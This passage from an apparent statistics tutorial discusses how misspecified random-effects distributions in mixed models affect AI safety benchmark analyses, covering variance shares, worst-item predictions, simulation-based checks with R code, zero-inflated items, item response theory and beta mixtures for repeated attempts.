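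This objection is convincing for detection rates, but it does not explain the biased variance estimates. The simulations that found this bias compared each estimate with a known true value, and the bias persisted with 1,600 patients. McCulloch and Neuhaus describe the literature on variance estimates as far from definitive, and their own simulation tested only one non-normal distribution at one variance.

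Their medical example suggests that the shape of the random-effects distribution can affect variance shares. They modelled high blood pressure in 1,378 women over four annual visits. The estimated effects of time, weight and medication were similar under every assumed distribution, but the variance between women was about 2.7 with a normal distribution and 1.6 with a distribution that allowed only three values. The latent shares for women were therefore 45% and 32%, respectively. The three-value distribution had the higher likelihood.

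Some of the most alarming results probably came from failed computations. When Litière and colleagues also gave each patient a separate time trend, they estimated an average trend of −0.13 when the true value was 1, and more than half of the fits did not converge. McCulloch and Neuhaus repeated this simulation and estimated 0.86, and 99% of their fits converged. They also considered the setting unrealistic, because a trend one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds at the last visit by 58.7 million. With a more plausible spread of trends, the estimate was 0.95.

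### Shares, rankings and the worst items

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. In a safety benchmark, an item corresponds to a patient and the AI models' answers correspond to repeated visits, which gives this comparison:

| Quantity in a safety evaluation | McCulloch and Neuhaus | Litière and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two AI models on the same items | almost no bias | bias under 5% |
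| Difference between two types of prompt | bias under 5% | up to about 12% at variances of 1 and 4, and 30% at 32 |
| Failure rate of a typical item | bias under 10%, but 20% or more in earlier work | far too many false positives in tests of the intercept |
| Variance component for items | negligible bias for one shape | large bias for several shapes |
| Predicted effect of one item | squared error up by about 5% to 20% | not tested |

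The figures from Litière and colleagues for prompt types and variances are for 1,600 patients.

Variance shares are the least reliable estimates when the random effects are not normally distributed. An evaluator who reports that items account for 55% of the latent variance should also give the share under at least one other random-effects distribution.

Comparisons between AI models on shared items are much safer, because each item's difficulty affects all the models. In a complete table with only main effects, the predicted AI model effects have the same order as the raw failure counts, whatever common distribution the analyst assumes. The comparisons are less safe if the analyst assumes the wrong distribution shape for the AI model × item effects. McCulloch and Neuhaus note that the estimate of a fixed effect can be biased when the random effect attached to it has a misspecified distribution,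 which could happen if an AI model has a few severe weaknesses.

A claim that an AI model meets a permitted failure rate is more vulnerable to non-normal random effects because it depends on the intercept and the variances. Tests in the 2008 study rejected the true intercept in up to 92% of data sets, even when the true variance was only 4. The average failure rate is easier to estimate than the intercept, as the two-group example shows, and an evaluator can also calculate it directly from the judgements.

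Predictions about the worst items can be poor even when the average prediction is good. In *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction*, Vu, Hui and colleagues (2024) simulated logistic data in which 90% of clusters lay slightly below the average and the other 10% were centred 2.56 above it in log-odds. With 200 clusters of 40 observations, the mean squared error of the predicted effects was 0.226 when they assumed a normal distribution and 0.116 when they fitted the correct mixture.

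Assuming a normal distribution pulls the estimates for extreme clusters towards the overall average, so in a safety evaluation the worst prompts would look safer than they are. Vu and colleagues also found that 95% intervals based on the average prediction error contained the true effect too rarely in the upper tail, even with the correct distribution. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous the ten worst prompts are should therefore test those prompts again, with enough answers to estimate each failure rate directly.

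### Why a histogram of predicted effects misleads

A plot of the predicted item effects can look normal even when the true effects are not, because the predictions are based on the assumption of normality. Suppose half of the items have an effect of −1 and half have +1, and the data measure each effect with a normal error whose standard deviation is 1. The two groups of measurements overlap so much that they form one broad hump. A mixed model that assumes normal effects then predicts each effect to be half its measurement, so a histogram of the predictions peaks at zero, even though no item has an effect of zero.

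Vu and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which Verbeke and Lesaffre (1996) found that predicted effects looked too normal when the true effects were not normally distributed. In the blood pressure example, McCulloch and Neuhaus plotted the predictions under four assumed distributions, and the shape of each histogram tended to match the assumed distribution.

A clearly non-normal histogram is more informative, but only when each item has many answers. Vu and colleagues report that Hui, Muller and Welsh found, in *Random Effects Misspecification Can Have Severe Consequences for Random Effects Inference*, that predicted effects in linear mixed models can resemble the true distribution once clusters are large enough. With few pass/fail answers, the predictions can look non-normal even if the true effects are normal. If 12 AI models each answer 200 items and all 12 pass the same 145,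 those 145 items get the same predicted effect and form a single spike in the histogram.

### Comparing observed and simulated counts

A better check compares the data with tables simulated from the fitted mixed model. The analyst counts how many items have no failures and how many have only failures, and then does the same for each simulated table. The simulation has to draw new item effects, because reusing the predicted ones would build the observed pattern into the comparison. In lme4, `simulate` draws new effects by default:

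```r
fails <- function(y) tapply(y, judgements$item, sum)
n     <- as.vector(table(judgements$item))
obs   <- as.vector(fails(judgements$fail))
sims  <- sapply(simulate(fit, nsim = 1000), fails)

sum(obs == 0);  quantile(colSums(sims == 0), c(.025, .975))  # no failures
sum(obs == n);  quantile(colSums(sims == n), c(.025, .975))  # only failures
```

With 200 items from the two-group example and 12 answers each, the expected counts are:

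| AI models that fail the item | True items | Fitted normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 148 | 145 |
| 1 or 2 | 13 | 27 |
| 3 to 9 | 38 | 21 |
| 10 to 12 | 1 | 7 |

The number of items without failures would not reveal that the normal fits poorly. The fitted normal predicts about three items that all 12 AI models fail, whereas the true number would almost always be zero. But about 5% of the simulated tables would also contain no such items, so a count of zero is only weak evidence against the normal. The middle of the distribution would show the poor fit clearly, because the simulations would rarely put more than 30 items between three and nine failures. Evaluators should therefore compare the whole distribution, not just its two ends.

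The check needs enough answers per item. With two answers, an item can have zero, one or two failures, and in this example a normal distribution can match all three proportions exactly. No test based on these counts could detect that the variance of 7.5 is wrong.

The same method works for other terms. An analyst can compare the failure rate recorded by the strictest rater, or the number of AI models with no failures, with the simulated values. With three raters, though, the rater comparison will detect only an extreme outlier.

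### Predictors and separate variances

If the check fails, the analyst should first look for a known difference that explains the groups. For example, the hard 20% of items may all contain a jailbreak. A fixed effect for jailbreaks would then explain the gap between −5 and 0, and the remaining item effects might well be close to normal. A developer would also learn what to work on, which a more flexible distribution would not show.

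Unequal variances can look like a non-normal distribution too. Suppose that item effects are normal within each of ten prompt families, with a variance of 1 in nine families and 13.5 in the tenth. The average variance is 2.25, as in the invented evaluation, but the pooled effects have far more extreme values than a normal distribution with that variance. A separate variance for each family describes them correctly. In brms, the terms for separate variances and for heavier tails are

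```r
(1 | gr(item, by = prompt_family))    # one item variance per family
(1 | gr(rater, dist = "student"))     # heavier tails for raters
```

Separate variances deserve priority because McCulloch and Neuhaus warn that ignoring highly unequal variances can cause substantial bias, while they consider a wrong shape mostly harmless. Estimating the variances separately makes each estimate less precise, with a relative standard error of at least 32% when each family has 20 items. Location-scale models reduce this loss of precision by treating the variances as related and pulling their estimates towards each other.

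### Heavier tails and mixtures

A Student *t* distribution suits data with a few outlying raters. With four degrees of freedom, about 4% of raters lie more than three scale units from the centre, compared with 0.3% under a normal distribution. One very strict rater then has less influence on the estimated spread of the others. The variance of this *t* distribution is twice the squared scale, and the analyst has to use that variance when calculating shares. Few evaluations have enough raters to estimate the degrees of freedom, so fixing them in advance and trying two or three values is more practical.

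Ignoring heavy tails may do little harm to the estimated overall distribution of the effects. In simulations with *t*-distributed effects, *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models* (2025) found that a fitted normal had the wrong standard deviation but a distribution curve close to the true one. The variance share would still be wrong. Fitting a *t* distribution instead would not solve the two-group problem, because it has only one peak.

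A mixture of normals can represent two groups. Litière and colleagues tried a mixture of two normals with equal variances on some of their simulated data, with 100 data sets per setting. For 200 patients and a true variance of 16, the median estimates were

| True shape | Single normal | Mixture of two normals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15.72 | 14.32 |
| Lopsided mixture | 6.31 | 11.92 |
| Power function | 6.18 | 7.46 |
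| Lognormal | 9.56 | 6.70 |

The mixture removed more than half of the bias for the shape it resembles most, but gave worse results for the lognormal. It was also sensitive to the starting values of the calculation.

A more flexible random-effects distribution can reduce accuracy in small data sets. McCulloch and Neuhaus found that when clusters had fewer than about ten observations, estimating the shape of their skewed distribution gave less accurate predictions than assuming a normal one. Vu and colleagues likewise found the normal distribution more accurate with 100 clusters of 20 observations each.

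Litière and colleagues recommend fitting several distributions and comparing the conclusions. In their schizophrenia trial, the estimated variance ranged from 9.5 with a uniform distribution to 28 with a mixture of two normals. The latent share for patients ranged from 74% to 89%, so patients differ greatly under all of these distributions. The normal distribution had the best AIC, a standard measure of fit, even though many patients never had a good result.

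### Items that nobody fails

Some items may be impossible to fail, perhaps because every AI model recognises the request and refuses it. An analyst can add a separate class for them. If π is the proportion of such items and *L* is the ordinary likelihood of an item's results, the likelihood becomes

- π + (1 − π)*L* for an item with no failures
- (1 − π)*L* for an item with at least one failure

The class has to apply to whole items, but standard software for "zero-inflated" data usually applies it to each row, which in the long table is a single judgement. The analyst would have to either combine the rows into one count per item, which loses the AI model effects, or write the likelihood by hand.

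Saying that a class of items can never produce an unsafe answer is a strong claim about safety. In the two-group example, the easy items have a failure rate of 0.7%. Over 60 attempts per item, a third of the easy items and practically all the hard ones would produce at least one unsafe answer, so 47% of all items would fail at least once. If the easy items could never fail, the figure would be 20%.

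With 12 answers for each of 200 items, the main evidence that failure on the easy items is possible would be about a dozen of them with a single failure each. A rater who wrongly labels 0.7% of safe answers as unsafe would produce about the same number. The evaluators should read those answers before deciding whether the failures are real or rater errors. Even if none of the 1,920 answers to the 160 easy items were unsafe, their true failure rate could be as high as about 0.16%, which matters when users make millions of requests.

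### Items that separate AI models more or less sharply

Unlike the ordinary mixed model, item response theory allows a safer AI model's advantage to vary systematically between items:

log-odds of failing = *b*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ*θ*ₘ

Here *b*ᵢ is the item's difficulty, *θ*ₘ is the AI model's tendency to fail and *a*ᵢ is the item's discrimination. If *a*ᵢ is 2, a difference of 1 in *θ*ₘ between two AI models becomes a difference of 2 on that item. If *a*ᵢ is zero, the item does not separate them.

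If the analyst leaves out discrimination, its variation becomes part of the AI model × item term. With an average *a*ᵢ of 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and an AI model variance of 0.64, this variation adds 0.5² × 0.64 = 0.16 to that variance component. These interactions are not normally distributed. They are largest for unusually safe or unsafe AI models on highly discriminating items, and close to zero for average AI models. Adding discrimination therefore makes sense when the residuals show this pattern and there are many AI models.

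### Beta mixtures for repeated attempts

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) avoids log-odds by using a mixture of one to four beta distributions to describe how one AI model's success probability varies between items. A beta distribution covers numbers between 0 and 1 and can pile up near 0, near 1 or at both ends, so it suits items that an AI model almost always passes or almost always fails. The method chooses the number of beta distributions using the BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

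Once fitted, the mixture predicts what would happen over many attempts. For a single beta distribution with parameters α and β, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + *k* − 1)/(α + β + *k* − 1)]

A safety evaluator can count an unsafe answer as the "success" and estimate how often a persistent user would eventually obtain one. Estimating this directly from each item's observed rate can be too optimistic, because it predicts no unsafe answers in 60 attempts for any item that produced none in five.

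Tironi and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions with 80 recorded attempts each. They predicted results over 60 attempts from only five and compared the predictions with estimates from all 80. The errors below are averages for two measures, the chance that every attempt succeeds and a summary of the chance that at least one does.

| Data | Items per test | Error with observed rates (points) | Error with beta mixture (points) |
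|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics contests, 20 AI models | 30 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Five newer mathematics contests | 30–53 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| Science questions | 3,600 | 13.7 | 1.4 |

The researchers recommend a standard direct formula when one already has as many attempts as one wants to predict, because it was more accurate in that case. With only 30 items, the intervals were also wide. On the AIME 2025 contest, they contained the reference value for all 20 AI models and all three measures tested, but spanned 25 to 30 percentage points on average.

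The BIC selected a single beta distribution in 95% of these fits, so most of the improvement came from estimating a shared distribution of item probabilities, and very little came from the mixture. The two-group example suggests why one component can be enough. A single beta distribution with the same mean and variance of failure probabilities predicts that 47% of items will fail at least once in 60 attempts, which matches the true figure. However, it also puts about 7% of items above a failure rate of 50%, where there are none, so a method can predict the results of repeated attempts well without finding the right shape.

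Tironi and colleagues also used prompt wordings instead of items as the units. With 300 observed answers on MMLU, the estimated distribution of accuracy across wordings was off by 3.7 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 for an item response method that used the same answers. Over three benchmarks and five budgets, the error was 46% lower on average.

The method analyses one AI model at a time and has no terms for raters or prompt families. Its analysis of wordings also does not account for differences in question difficulty. It therefore cannot replace a mixed model for dividing variation among AI models, items and raters. It is more useful as a supplement when one AI model has answered each prompt several times and the evaluators want to know what a user could get by trying again.
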